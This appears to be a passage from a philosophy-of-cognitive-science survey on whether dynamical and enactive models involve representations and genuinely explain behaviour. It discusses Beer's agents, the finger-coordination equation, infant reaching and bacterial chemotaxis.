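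Beer had said that his network, considered on its own, doesn't know the difference between circles and diamonds. Clark also suspects that in a creature that really does know it, researchers would find inner states that code for the shapes. This is a prediction about systems nobody had analysed, and Clark admits that he may seem to be moving the goalposts. But it is fair to ask about such creatures if dynamicists want to extend conclusions from the agent to people.

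### Representation-hungry problems

The goalposts had started somewhere else. In 1994 Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that the dynamicists' favourite examples are all problems of a kind that doesn't need representations. They called the other kind *representation-hungry*. It has two varieties:

- Problems about things that are absent, that don't exist or that might have happened, such as planning next summer's holiday or wondering what would have happened if the train had been late.
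- Problems that require the same response to things with nothing obvious in common physically. Valuable objects include stamps, paintings and oil wells, and no simple pattern of light distinguishes them from worthless ones.

The governor, the outfielder and Beer's circle catcher all deal with things that are present, so they provide very little evidence about the Paris planner.

Beer accepts some of this, but replies to the point about absence that a system needs only internal state to go beyond what it is sensing. If its state depends on what happened earlier, it can respond differently to the same situation on different occasions, carry out a sequence of actions without prompts, and prepare for what is coming. Any dynamical system that changes slowly enough compared with its surroundings will respond differently to the same situation on different occasions. Few people would say that every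 physical system with an internal state has representations, so an agent's ability to go beyond what it is sensing doesn't show that it represents anything.

That is correct, so memory alone doesn't establish representation, but it doesn't show that remembering agents lack representations. Consider the model neuron that stays switched on after a long enough push. Suppose that a motor responds to its state after the push is over and turns the animal towards where food usually is after a long push. The neuron's state correlates with the earlier push. If evolution kept the connection because of that correlation, the motor uses the state because it stands for the push, even though the push is over. This state passes all three tests, and it is hard to see what else a very simple representation could be. It isn't a symbol in a language of thought, but Bechtel points out that cognitive scientists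 have always disagreed about the *format* of representations. Van Gelder and Port themselves say that states, attractors and trajectories can all have representational status. For them, a dynamical system differs from a computer in that its rules apply to numerical quantities and not to the representations as such.

Simulated agents can also pass the test of absence. Gallagher and Beer's agents acted on what they could no longer sense, and so did the agent that Beer and Williams analysed. When Beer and Williams's agent judges the second object, the first has gone, so something has to carry the information about the first.

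*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* proposes a way to measure this. Its simulated agents have to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and the blocks drift to the left or right as they fall. A single glimpse can show where a block is but not which way it is moving, so the agent has to combine what it senses now with what it sensed before. Let E be the relevant facts about the environment, S the current state of the agent's sensors and M the state of the rest of its network. The measure is

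$$R = H(E\mid S) - H(E\mid S, M)$$

where H is uncertainty in bits. R is how much the inner state reduces someone's uncertainty about the world once they already know what the sensors register. Suppose a block is equally likely to be drifting left or right, and the current reading doesn't show which. The uncertainty is one bit. If the network's state reliably differs between the two cases, the uncertainty drops to zero and R is one bit. An agent whose inner state merely copied its sensors would have an R of zero, however well the copy matched the world.

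R rose as the networks evolved to do the task better, and also during an agent's lifetime as it observed its surroundings. So even in very small networks, selection for a task that needs memory produced inner states with information about the world that the senses weren't supplying. This is some of the best evidence that minimal agents can have something like representations.

R measures how much information an agent's inner states carry about the world beyond what its sensors currently provide, but not whether the agent uses that information. A stone that is still warm after dark carries information about the afternoon that the dark sky doesn't, so it would have a positive R even though no part of the stone uses its warmth. R rose along with performance, which suggests that the agents were using the information. To establish this, researchers would have to change the inner state and check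 that the agent then behaves as if the block were moving the other way.

### Attractors that stand for smells

Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, an essay written in 2000, suggests that dynamical systems can have representations because their attractors can stand for aspects of the world. His main example comes from Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in rabbits' olfactory bulbs, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. Before a smell arrives, the activity is chaotic. On their model, each smell the rabbit has learned then sends the bulb into its own repeating cycle, while an unfamiliar smell leaves it in a separate chaotic state from which a new cycle can develop. The rabbit doesn't have to search through a list of known smells, because all the cycles are easy to reach from chaos.

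The cycles correlate with smells. To tell whether the brain uses them as representations, we would need to know what the rest of the brain does with them. Since the cycles arise when the rabbit sniffs, recordings like these don't test whether they can stand in for an absent smell. Learning a new smell slightly shifts the cycles for the old ones. Hutson takes the survival of the old cycles as evidence that a messy, changing brain can support stable representations. Freeman instead argued that neuroscientists could do without the idea of representation.

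Hutson also suggests that people resist calling the governor's arms a representation because the arms both indicate the engine's speed and push the valve shut. He proposes that an element is a representation if we can separate its informational role from its particular physical means. The separation is obvious in many modern engines, where a faint electrical signal varies with speed and a separate motor moves the valve.

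Hipólito (2022), in *Cognition Without Neural Representation*, thinks neuroscientists went wrong by treating brain activity as the passing of information. She borrows a comparison with tennis. Physicists describe a racket hitting a ball as a transfer of energy, and nobody calls the stroke an input to the ball. She thinks we should describe how neurons affect one another in the same way. The comparison fits Watt's arms better than it fits neurons. A racket supplies the energy with which the ball flies off, but a neuron that excites another supplies almost none of the energy of the response. That energy comes from differences in electrical charge and chemical concentration that the second cell maintains. In that respect neurons are more like the electronic governor.

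Hipólito's main argument is that representations in a computational model of the brain don't show that the brain contains representations. Scientists use these models to work out what kind of activity produced their data, and the models contain representations because scientists put them there. Meteorologists' models likewise have variables that stand for air pressure, but nobody thinks the atmosphere contains those variables. As an alternative, she recommends dynamic causal modelling, in which researchers compare hypotheses about how strongly activity in one brain region influences activity in another.

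She is right that a successful model with representations in it doesn't prove that the brain has them, but the same caution applies to dynamical models. The comparison with the weather leaves out the main reason for attributing representations to people, which is that they, unlike the atmosphere, act sensibly with regard to places and events that aren't affecting them. A map of how brain regions influence one another would not by itself explain how the planner in London avoids a closed bridge in Paris.

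Some of the disagreement may persist because researchers aren't sure what they mean by "representation". Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed more than 700 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, and found them uncertain about which kinds of brain activity involve representations. They tended to prefer plain causal descriptions, such as "a brain area responds to a stimulus". Favela and Machery raise the possibility of reforming or abandoning the concept. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, is wary of treating the wide use of a word as a doctrine when it isn't clear what its users are committed to.

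### Representations outside the head

Even a definition that everyone accepted would not necessarily put representations in the brain. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), an ecological psychologist who had long admired van Gelder's argument conceded that Bechtel might be right about the governor, but noticed that information in the environment meets the same conditions. For example, the acceleration of a fly ball's image correlates with where the ball will land, and a fielder following Chapman's rule uses the acceleration for that reason. The acceleration is therefore a pattern in the light that meets the conditions of correlation and use.

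The pattern fails the test of absence because it vanishes when the ball does. That test favours something that lasts and that the agent keeps with it. A brain state can meet that description, but so can Otto's notebook, which he uses to find a museum he can't see. Someone who wants to argue from representation that cognition takes place in the brain therefore has to add a condition that notebooks don't meet, such as Adams and Aizawa's requirement that the content not depend on convention. Few dynamicists accept that condition, and Hutto and Myin think nobody has managed to explain it.

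## Whether dynamical models explain behaviour or only describe it

Chemero's epistemological claim was that we may be able to explain a cognitive system without mentioning representations, even if it has some. This assumes that dynamical models explain behaviour. Critics have long suspected that the models only summarise it, as a fitted curve summarises data points.

Two accounts of explanation matter here. On the *covering-law* account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, we explain an event by showing that it follows from a general law and the starting conditions. Newton's laws, together with the present positions and speeds of the earth and moon, imply where the moon will be next Tuesday, so they explain why it will be there. On the *mechanistic* account, we explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts and activities that produce it. A physiologist explains how blood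 circulates by describing the chambers and valves of the heart, what each does and in what order.

Bechtel argued in 1998 that some dynamical models fit the covering-law account of explanation better than the mechanistic one, and thought they complemented mechanistic explanations. According to Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, many philosophers came to think that dynamical models in general fit the covering-law account. That puts dynamicists in an awkward position, because psychologists usually treat a law of behaviour as something they still have to explain. People remember the middle of a list badly, but few psychologists would accept this as the explanation of why someone forgot the middle of her shopping list.

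### Two wagging fingers

Some people start by pointing both index fingers forward and wagging them from side to side in parallel, like the windscreen wipers on most cars. If they gradually speed up, at some point their fingers slip into mirroring each other, both moving in and then both moving out. The fingers go on mirroring each other if they then slow down. People who start with the mirror pattern don't switch as they speed up.

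Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a model of this in 1985. Its only variable, φ, is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. Researchers call the mirror pattern *in phase* (φ = 0), because the same muscles in each hand contract at the same time, and the parallel pattern *antiphase* (φ = π, or 180°). The model is

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

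where a and b are positive and the ratio b/a gets smaller as the fingers speed up.

Both sine terms are zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π, so φ can stay at either value if nothing disturbs it. To find out what a small disturbance does to the antiphase pattern, let φ = π + ε, where ε is small. Then sin φ ≈ −ε and sin 2φ ≈ 2ε, which gives

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx (a - 4b)\,\varepsilon$$

The disturbance dies away if b/a is above 1/4, but below that it grows, and antiphase is no longer an attractor. Near φ = 0 the same calculation gives −(a + 4b)ε, so the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed. When the fingers slow down, antiphase becomes an attractor again, but they don't switch back because they are already in the in-phase pattern, which is still stable.

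The model makes less obvious predictions too. The boundary between the two patterns is at cos φ = −a/4b. Antiphase movement therefore recovers from any jolt smaller than about 76° when b/a is 1, but only from jolts smaller than about 34° when b/a is 0.3. If a stays the same, the fingers also take fifteen times as long to recover from a small jolt at 0.3 as at 1. Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, report that experimenters have observed this slowing near the switch, as well as the failure to switch back.

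A later version of the equation adds random noise and a constant that represents any difference between the two limbs. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a constant of 0.1 shifts the in-phase pattern by about 2° and the antiphase pattern by about 6°, so two unlike limbs should deviate more from exact antiphase than from exact in-phase movement. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, say that experimenters have tested several new predictions from the model, especially from this version.

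So the finger model clearly gives a covering-law explanation. Given the speed and the starting pattern, the equation implies which pattern the fingers will settle into. But part of its success was guaranteed. Zednik (2009), in *The Varieties of Dynamicism*, notes that it is the simplest equation that accounts for the data. The first sine term alone would give one stable pattern, and the second term is there to provide the other. The switch is therefore weak evidence for the model, since its inventors already knew about it, and the slowing is better evidence.

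### Variables that correspond to no part of the body

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver deny that the finger model explains anything by itself. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), they argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The phase difference and the speed are features of the movement itself, and neither corresponds to a nerve, a muscle or a connection between them. Craver had earlier made the same distinction in *When mechanistic models explain*, using Ptolemy's astronomy, which models the paths of the planets across the night sky but doesn't explain them.

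The equation works for fingers because two moving fingers behave as a pair of coupled oscillators, but it can't be used to tell which other systems do. Zednik points out that if we knew how the nerves and muscles produce the coordination, we could work out when the equation should hold and when it should fail. For example, we might be able to predict how a stroke would affect the coordination. With only the equation, we would have to measure the patient's movements and then fit new values of a and b.

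Kaplan and Craver also point out that Kelso himself later studied the brain. With Viktor Jirsa and Armin Fuchs, he applied a *neural field* model to brain recordings of people tapping in time to a sound. The model treats the cortex as a continuous sheet across which activity spreads. One patch of the sheet is driven by the sound, another is driven by the finger's movement, and a third moves the finger. Kaplan and Craver conclude that even a leading dynamicist now appears to recognise the importance of mechanisms.

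Lamb and Chemero call this "The Scott Freaking Kelso Argument" and think it misreads the research. The neural field model is itself a dynamical model, and an equation of the same form as the finger equation can be derived from it at the level of the cortex. They take this as a sign that the same constraints govern the system at several scales. They also deny that the model describes a mechanism, by which they mean a system of distinct parts whose effects on one another are roughly linear.

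They are right that Kelso did not abandon dynamics. But Kaplan and Craver require only that elements of the model correspond to elements of the mechanism, and patches that correspond to auditory and motor areas seem to meet this requirement, however strongly they interact. *Moving parts* (Kaplan, 2015) treats dynamical mathematics as a way of describing how a mechanism's activities unfold over time. On that view, Kelso could look for mechanisms and still be a dynamicist.

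### Prediction and unification

Stepp and colleagues argue, for three main reasons, that dynamical models can explain without mechanisms. The equations are law-like, so a particular event follows from them and the local conditions. They also apply to situations nobody has observed, and so suggest new experiments. Finally, the best dynamical models cover apparently unrelated phenomena with a small group of closely related equations. Researchers have used the finger equation and its extensions to study attention, learning, handedness, speech, and people coordinating with each other. In 1993 Steven Bressler and colleagues found coordination among brain areas during perceptual tasks that also fits the equation.

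Prediction alone is not enough to explain behaviour. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, and forcing the needle down won't make it rain. The finger model does better because it predicts the effects of changing something. For example, an experimenter can produce the switch by telling people to speed up. Stepp and colleagues' standard is most plausible if it requires predictions of this kind.

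Unification also has some explanatory value. Newton could not say how bodies attract each other across empty space, but his law explained why apples fall and why planets stay in orbit by showing that the same force is responsible for both. The range of the finger equation is much less certain, because it holds only for systems that happen to be coupled in the right way, whereas Newton's law was supposed to hold for all bodies.

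Stepp and colleagues' own example is the body clock. Many organisms prepare for dawn before it comes and keep up a daily rhythm for a while in constant darkness. Bechtel explains this by a mechanism. In fruit flies, a gene called *per* makes a protein that eventually switches the gene off, and the gene starts working again as the protein breaks down. The amount of protein lags about eight hours behind the gene's messenger RNA, and mutations in the gene change the rhythm. Bechtel also thinks the clock represents the time of day.

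Stepp and colleagues offer a model that needs no such representation. A variable x stands for the cycle of light and dark, and a variable y for the organism:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = g(y) + k\,\big(x(t) - y(t-\tau)\big)$$

f and g describe how each would change by itself, k is the strength of the coupling and τ is a delay. The coupling pushes the organism's *earlier* state towards the present state of the light. If f and g are the same, then y(t) = x(t + τ) is a solution, so the organism runs ahead of the light by τ, though nothing in it calculates what the light will do. y still ran ahead in simulations where f and g differed. When Stepp and colleagues replaced the light with a constant zero, the rhythm of y died away, abruptly or gradually depending on the strength of the coupling. Real rhythms in plants, bacteria and pigeons also fade either abruptly or gradually.

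The model shows that anticipating something doesn't require an internal prediction of it. But it is a much weaker account of real clocks than Bechtel's. Many equations produce a rhythm that fades in the dark, and a biologist can't learn from this one which molecule to alter. Stepp and colleagues give the time it takes to make a protein as an example of the delay they mean. If biologists could show that τ measures this time in a real organism, the model would begin to meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement.

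### Infants who reach to the wrong place

In a 2011 paper, Zednik argues that dynamical models are not all alike, because scientists can use equations to describe a law or a mechanism. One of his examples of a model that describes a mechanism is the 2001 model by Esther Thelen, Schöner and colleagues of infants who watch someone hide a toy at a new place, B, but reach for it at its old hiding place, A.

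The model represents the planning of a reach as a field of activation u over all the places x to which the infant could reach:

$$\tau\,\frac{\partial u(x,t)}{\partial t} = -u(x,t) + S(x,t) + g[u(x')]$$

$$S = S_{\text{task}} + S_{\text{specific}} + S_{\text{memory}}$$

Activation decays (−u) and responds to the input S. The *task* input comes from the unchanging layout, such as the two covers. The *specific* input comes from seeing where the toy goes. The *memory* input is a trace of earlier reaches. The last term in the first equation makes points in the field excite or inhibit one another, and τ sets how fast activation changes. The infant reaches to a place when activation there passes a threshold.

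A simple calculation, which leaves out the interaction between points, shows how this produces the mistake. Suppose that each cover contributes 2 units of activation, that memory adds 1 unit at A, and that hiding the toy adds 4 units at B, which halve every second. Just after the toy disappears, B leads by 6 to 3. After two seconds they are level, and after three seconds A leads by 3 to 2.5, so an infant who has to wait that long reaches to A. If the interaction is strong enough, however, the early peak at B sustains itself after the input has faded, much as the single model neuron stays switched on after a push, and the infant reaches to B.

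In the full model, the researchers change the strength of the interaction to represent development. A low value reproduces the errors of infants between 7 and 12 months old, and a higher value reproduces the correct reaches of older infants. Port reported that infants make fewer errors after a single earlier reach or with a more interesting toy. The inputs explain both effects, because a single reach leaves a weaker memory trace at A and a more interesting toy gives a stronger input at B. In 1999 Linda Smith, Thelen and colleagues found that infants make the same mistake when there is no toy and the experimenter only waves the covers, which is hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that the mistake is about hidden objects.

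The philosopher Joel Walmsley considers this a covering-law explanation, because the model is an equation from which researchers deduce what infants will do. Zednik replies that Thelen and colleagues wanted more than an equation that fits. The reaching data do not require three separate inputs. The researchers separated the inputs because they thought the infant's planning system combines three processes, and they discussed which brain areas might be involved.

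Zednik's reading seems right, but he describes only the outline of a mechanism. The three inputs correspond to the covers, the toy and the number of earlier reaches, which researchers can change separately. The interaction strength has less support, because researchers chose its value to match the infants' behaviour. The claim that it increases with age is therefore a hypothesis until someone measures it in some other way.

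### A mechanism that includes the falling object

Zednik's other example is Beer's circle catcher. Zednik identifies the agent's network and its surroundings as the parts of a mechanism, and their effects on each other as its activities. Beer explained the network's contribution by the activity of single neurons, as biologists explain an organ by its tissues and a tissue by its cells.

Some philosophers, including Wheeler, had argued that mechanistic explanation breaks down when parts continuously influence each other, because we can no longer say what each part contributes. Beer got round this by holding the object still to make his map, which we can use to control the agent. When he shrank the central region in which the agent stops, the agent avoided objects more often, correctly or not, and when he enlarged the region, it caught more of them. Zednik predicts that a faster agent would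 overshoot more often. Beer's description therefore meets Craver's standard that a good description of a mechanism should let us manipulate it.

If Zednik is right, the mechanism extends outside the agent. Craver holds that a mechanism includes everything relevant to the phenomenon we want to explain, and scanning requires an object. But, as with the cricket's ear, this depends on the choice of phenomenon. Zednik acknowledges that we could instead ask how the network converts sensory input into movement, and the mechanism for that would be inside the agent. Bechtel defends a similar restriction for people and locates the mechanisms behind mental phenomena in the mind or brain. Zednik thinks Bechtel should give this up because of research on how people and animals use their surroundings.

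Explaining this agent is also different from explaining an animal. Kaplan and Craver ask how the parts of a model correspond to the parts of the thing it models. Beer's equations correspond perfectly to the simulated agent because they define it, but they don't correspond to any particular animal, so they don't explain how any animal tells one shape from another.

### Treating a variable as a constant

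Beer's map holds the object still, but real objects in the agent's world are always moving, which raises a question about what the map describes. Weinberger and Allen (2022), in *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition*, point out that dynamicists routinely treat changing quantities as fixed, often without saying so. In van Gelder's own example, the engine's speed is a fixed number in the equation for the governor's arms but a variable in the equation for the engine. Beer and Williams call this a *quasistatic approximation*, in which the theorist treats a changing system as a series of snapshots.

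This method can also reveal discrete structure. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and the pairing sometimes reversed without warning. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. The researchers held each smell constant to find the attractors, then recorded the network's state at the end of every smell and every reward or punishment. The states fell into clusters, and the agent moved among the clusters in one of two cycles, depending on which smell currently meant food. Punishment could switch it from one cycle to the other. The researchers could therefore summarise the agent as a finite state machine, a device with a few discrete states and rules for moving between them.

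Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor can't be divided into computational steps because its operation is smooth and continuous. Weinberger and Allen object that we can't infer from a system's smooth equations that it has no such steps. The three-neuron agent has smooth equations too, yet its attractors and the paths between them give us a good reason to divide its behaviour into a few states.

They add that a division in a model isn't necessarily a division in the system. Van Gelder had made a similar point about coupled systems. It affects Zednik's case too, because splitting Beer's system in two helps explain the scanning but doesn't show that the system must have exactly these two parts.

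### Oil droplets that find their way

*Minimal model explanations of cognition* (Brancazio and Meyer, 2023) examines another way a simple model might explain. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that some models explain without accurately describing a mechanism. For example, physicists can simulate a flowing liquid with a grid of points and a few crude particles. The simulation gets the flow right because the grid shares a few essential features with real liquids: effects are local, quantities such as momentum are conserved, and the system behaves the same way in different directions. Systems that behave alike on a large scale, whatever they consist of, belong to the same *universality class*.

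The swimming oil droplets made by Martin Hanczyc and colleagues might be an equally simple minimal model of cognition. A chemical in each droplet reacts at the surface with the surrounding alkaline water, which makes the surface tension uneven. This sets the oil flowing, and the flow moves the droplet and brings more of the chemical to the surface. Droplets can follow a gradient of acidity, and in another group's experiment they found the shortest way through a maze with an attractant at its exit. They also leave chemical trails that affect where they go later, which researchers have compared to memory.

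The philosopher Patrick McGivern drew a dilemma from Batterman and Rice's account, on which a minimal model belongs to the same class as what it models. Either droplets are cognitive, or they aren't good minimal models of cognition.

Brancazio and Meyer reject the idea that cognition forms such a class. For the sake of argument, they take cognition to be the coupling of sensing and movement in a way that serves the system's own needs. A droplet's attractant isn't its fuel, and reaching it doesn't help keep the droplet going. The slime mould *Physarum* also leaves a trail. It avoids the trail to keep from searching the same ground twice, but crosses it when there is nowhere new to go. Droplets don't adjust to their needs in this way, so two behaviours can look the same and still differ in kind.

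Matthew Egbert has suggested that droplets do something closer to maintaining themselves, since the reaction at their surface drives them towards conditions that speed it up. Brancazio and Meyer answer that this is a fact about the surface chemistry, not a response by the whole droplet. That distinction is hard to draw, as living things also consist of chemical reactions. Their stronger argument is that nobody has found a short list of features, comparable to locality and conservation in liquids, that accounts for all cognitive behaviour, so we have no reason to think that a droplet and an animal behave alike for the same underlying reason.

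Brancazio and Meyer think simple agents are useful in a different way. A working agent can show that a task doesn't require the inner machinery people had assumed, as Beer's circle catcher did for shape detectors. Simple models also give theorists a concrete case for trying out a concept. Beer, for example, took two identical gliders from the Game of Life and disturbed them in different ways, then in the same way. One survived the last disturbance and the other disintegrated, which gives a precise meaning to the claim that a system's history changes how it responds. Brancazio and Meyer accept that analyses of such agents explain what the agents do, but not how any organism works.

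### What a model has to deliver

The philosopher Lauren Ross thinks that the minimal-model standard does fit some models in neuroscience, and she uses that standard to argue against Kaplan and Craver's claim that a model explains more as it includes more mechanistic detail. She considers neurons that differ in molecular make-up but begin to fire in the same way as their input increases. Mathematicians can show that detailed models of these neurons all reduce to one simple equation near the point where firing begins. Ross argues that this derivation explains why the molecular differences don't matter, and that adding the details back would obscure that explanation.

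The finger model can be defended on similar grounds. If two identical oscillators influence each other weakly and equally, the equation for the phase difference between them must be a sum of sine terms, of which the finger model keeps the first two. Every such term is zero at φ = 0 and φ = π. Two fingers and two people swinging their legs share these patterns because of the symmetry between the partners, whatever connects them. We still need the details to find a and b, and so the speed at which the switch happens.

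So a dynamical model can meet at least three standards. Stepp and colleagues require it to predict what happens under new conditions, and preferably to cover different phenomena. Kaplan and Craver require its terms to correspond to parts and activities of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The minimal-model standard requires an explanation of why systems with different parts behave alike.

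| Model | Prediction and unification | Correspondence to a mechanism | Minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fingers | Yes, on both counts | Not by itself; the neural field model adds some | Yes, for pairs that are alike and weakly coupled |
| Body clock with a delay | Reproduces known rhythms | Only if the delay matches a real one | Not shown |
| Infant reaching | Predicts how errors change with the task | Partly; the processes are clearer than their place in the brain | Not shown |
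| Beer's circle catcher | Predicts new behaviour of this agent | Complete for the agent, absent for animals | Not shown |

The standard that matters depends on the question. Someone who wonders why two people fall into the same coordination patterns as two fingers needs an explanation that leaves out nerves and muscles, because neither connects one person to another. A doctor who wants to restore a patient's coordination after a stroke needs to know which connections produce it.

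## Whether enactive accounts explain cognition or rename it

Critics think enactive theorists have redefined "cognition" rather than explained it. If the word means a living agent's regulated interaction with its world, then cognition is not confined to the brain, because an interaction with the world involves the world. That follows from the definition and needs no evidence. Similarly, if "digestion" meant everything an animal does to feed itself, digestion would take place partly outside the body, but physiologists would know no more about the stomach than before. The enactive definition doesn't explain how people and animals think and behave intelligently, which is what cognitive scientists wanted to know.

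Enactive theorists face two complaints. One is that they win the argument about where cognition takes place by changing the meaning of "cognition". The other is that their vocabulary adds nothing to what biologists and psychologists can already explain. A theorist who changes the meaning of the word could still have something useful to say about living things.

### Thinking and behaving

Ken Aizawa, who with Fred Adams had defended the brain-bound view against Clark, develops the first complaint in *The Enactivist Revolution* (2014). He goes back to a 1958 paper by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, which treated problem solving as behaviour, explained partly by information processing in the brain. People also describe the whole process of working out a sum on paper as thinking. Aizawa compares this to "filling up the car", which includes slowing down, pulling into the petrol station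 and switching off the engine, although only the pumping puts petrol in the tank.

Some enactive and embodied theorists use "cognition" for the behaviour itself. Maturana described cognition as behaviour that helps to maintain the system producing it, and Chemero proposes to understand cognition as intelligent behaviour. Aizawa doesn't object to the new usage itself, but he does object when people adopt it and then claim to have discovered something about cognition in the old sense. For example, Hutto and Myin cite Brooks's robots and Webb's crickets to show that cognition doesn't require representations. Aizawa answers that these cases show only that some *behaviour* doesn't require them. Computationalists never said that all behaviour requires representations, and they can agree that a plant grows towards the light without representing it.

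Aizawa makes the same complaint about Froese and colleagues, who built the two agents that hear each other. They define cognition as "viable conduct", and conduct obviously extends beyond the brain, since hammering in a nail involves an arm, a hammer and a nail. They also try to persuade readers who assume that cognition is in the brain, but Aizawa thinks their argument may backfire. They hold that the whole system has different kinds of properties from its parts. If the brain's properties are the cognitive ones, as these readers assume, that difference is a reason to suspect that the whole system's properties are not cognitive.

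Aizawa's clearest case is a definition Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed in 2004. They distinguish events that change an organism's internal state from events that change its surroundings or its relation to them. A system is cognitive if events of the first kind trigger events of the second kind in a way that is, roughly, good for the system. Falling down the stairs therefore counts as cognitive if the fall makes you tense your muscles and this limits the damage. Aizawa imagines Jane, who sees clouds, wonders whether to take an umbrella, decides that she has too much to carry, and gets drenched. Because this was bad for her, the definition implies that her deliberation wasn't cognitive, although it would have been if the rain had held off.

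Bourgine and Stewart could answer that what matters is whether this kind of deliberation generally serves people well, not whether it did this time. That would deal with Jane's case but not the case of the stairs. Stewart later concluded from the definition that cognition and life are fundamentally the same phenomenon, and that this solves the problem of mind and matter in principle. Aizawa points out that the traditional problem was how beliefs and decisions can move a body, and why the sea smells like anything to us. Relating falls and breathing to biology doesn't answer either question.

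Aizawa describes his aim as clarification and accepts that not all enactive theorists equate cognition with behaviour. For example, Watt's governor and Beer's circle catcher both behave, but Di Paolo and Thompson don't count either as cognitive, because neither has its own existence at stake. However, their conclusion that the body is part of cognition still follows from their definition of cognition, so it is only as well supported as that definition.

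The claim that cognition requires representations can also become true by definition. Suppose psychologists explain crickets' mate-finding by positing an internal map, and then Webb shows that a cricket doesn't need one. If the psychologists reply that finding a mate was mere behaviour all along, no discovery about behaviour could ever count against the claim. Aizawa allows that someone might still find evidence against it, namely a mechanism inside the cricket that is plausibly cognitive but contains no representations. But to recognise such a mechanism, researchers would need a criterion for cognition that doesn't mention representations, and he doesn't offer one in this paper.

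Enactive theorists also have no agreed meaning of "cognition" to depart from. Akagi (2021), in *Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behavior*, observes that cognitive scientists disagree dramatically about which things are cognition, which is unusual in a science. The definition in Akagi's title covers more or less depending on how people interpret its terms, and Akagi intends the different readings to match scientists' actual disagreements. So everyone in the dispute is choosing a definition to some extent.

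Dynamicists can also defend themselves without a universal definition of cognition. Favela and Martin (2017) reply to critics who doubted that dynamical research was about cognition. In *“Cognition” And Dynamical Cognitive Science*, they say that some cognitive phenomena probably do involve representations and stay "in-between the ears", but that many do not. This position is more modest than the enactive one and harder to call empty, because dynamicists have to argue for it case by case.

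### Two accounts of one bacterium

The second complaint is easier to judge with an example, and enactive theorists most often use the bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient.

Biologists can explain the swimming in detail. When there is little sugar outside the cell, receptor proteins in its membrane keep an enzyme called CheA active. CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors that turn the cell's flagella (the filaments that propel it) and makes them reverse. The bundle of filaments then comes apart and the cell tumbles. More sugar makes CheA less active, so the cell tumbles less often and keeps going in the same direction. Meanwhile, slower enzymes adjust the receptors until tumbling returns to its usual rate. The cell therefore responds to changes in the sugar over the last few seconds, not to the absolute amount.

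Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, accepts all of this chemistry but adds the enactive point that sugar is food only in relation to a cell that maintains itself, not because of the sugar's structure or even how it binds to the membrane.

He is right that nothing is food except to something that can use it, but a biochemist would agree, and could name the enzymes that break the sugar down. It is harder to find anything about the swimming that only the second account explains. The philosopher Donn Welton objected to the idea that organisms "enact" their worlds, because the sugar also leads the cells up the gradient. Thompson agreed, but insisted that the relationship isn't symmetrical, because a living thing can adjust its own coupling with its surroundings, as a gliding bird does with the wind, while the surroundings typically can't. The distinction is reasonable, but both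 philosophers expect the bacterium to take the same path.

The enactive account does suggest one testable claim, that a cell's metabolism should influence its swimming. This holds for some species, but Adler's experiments counted against it in *E. coli*. The cells swam towards chemicals they could hardly use and ignored some that they metabolised extensively, and some mutants could use a chemical but no longer swim towards it. One of the chemicals Adler found they ignored was glycerol, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues later found that it attracts *E. coli* at similar concentrations.

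In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated cells that have no receptors and whose metabolism controls their swimming directly, rather than merely influencing a pathway from receptors to motors. Each cell takes in a raw material and a source of energy, which a catalyst inside the cell uses to make more of itself. The catalyst also steadily breaks down, so a cell without supplies loses its metabolism. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles so often that it stays put, while a hungry one wanders until it comes across food.

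The basic experiment, run ten times, started with 100 simulated cells spread evenly over a square 200 units wide and food concentrated around one point. The cells gathered around the food. Variations reproduced the effects seen in real bacteria when experimenters block the use of one food or supply another. The cells also moved away from a concentrated patch of poison when food was spread evenly.

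Two further experiments went beyond reproducing known results. In one, the cells could use a substance only if they had first picked up a missing ingredient elsewhere, and only those that had done so were attracted to it. In the other, 5,000 cells (from 50 runs) faced gradients of two resources at right angles, plus a patch of poison. They gathered where the combination allowed their metabolism to keep running, rather than where either resource was richest.

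These results might also help explain how *E. coli*, with only five types of receptor, responds appropriately to about fifty chemicals. A cell that could register how well its metabolism was running wouldn't need a separate sensor for each thing that affected it.

Enactive theorists have produced a model with testable consequences, and they seem to have been the first to simulate swimming controlled by metabolism. But it isn't clear how much the concepts of autonomy and sense-making contributed. Egbert and colleagues remark that the cycle in which the catalyst makes more of itself isn't strictly necessary for the behaviour, and that a much simpler reaction could have produced a large part of it. The predictions come mainly from letting metabolism control the motors, an idea biologists had considered since at least 1953, long before anyone described it in enactive terms.

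*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert 2013) describes a later model that compared cells that respond only to their surroundings with cells that respond only to their metabolism. In some situations, each type failed to do what it needed to survive, and a simple switch was enough to combine the two ways of responding. The types also produced different patterns of movement depending on the cells' metabolic history, and biologists could look for these patterns in real colonies. This work is useful, but someone could do all of it while thinking that "sense-making" is just another name for swimming towards food.

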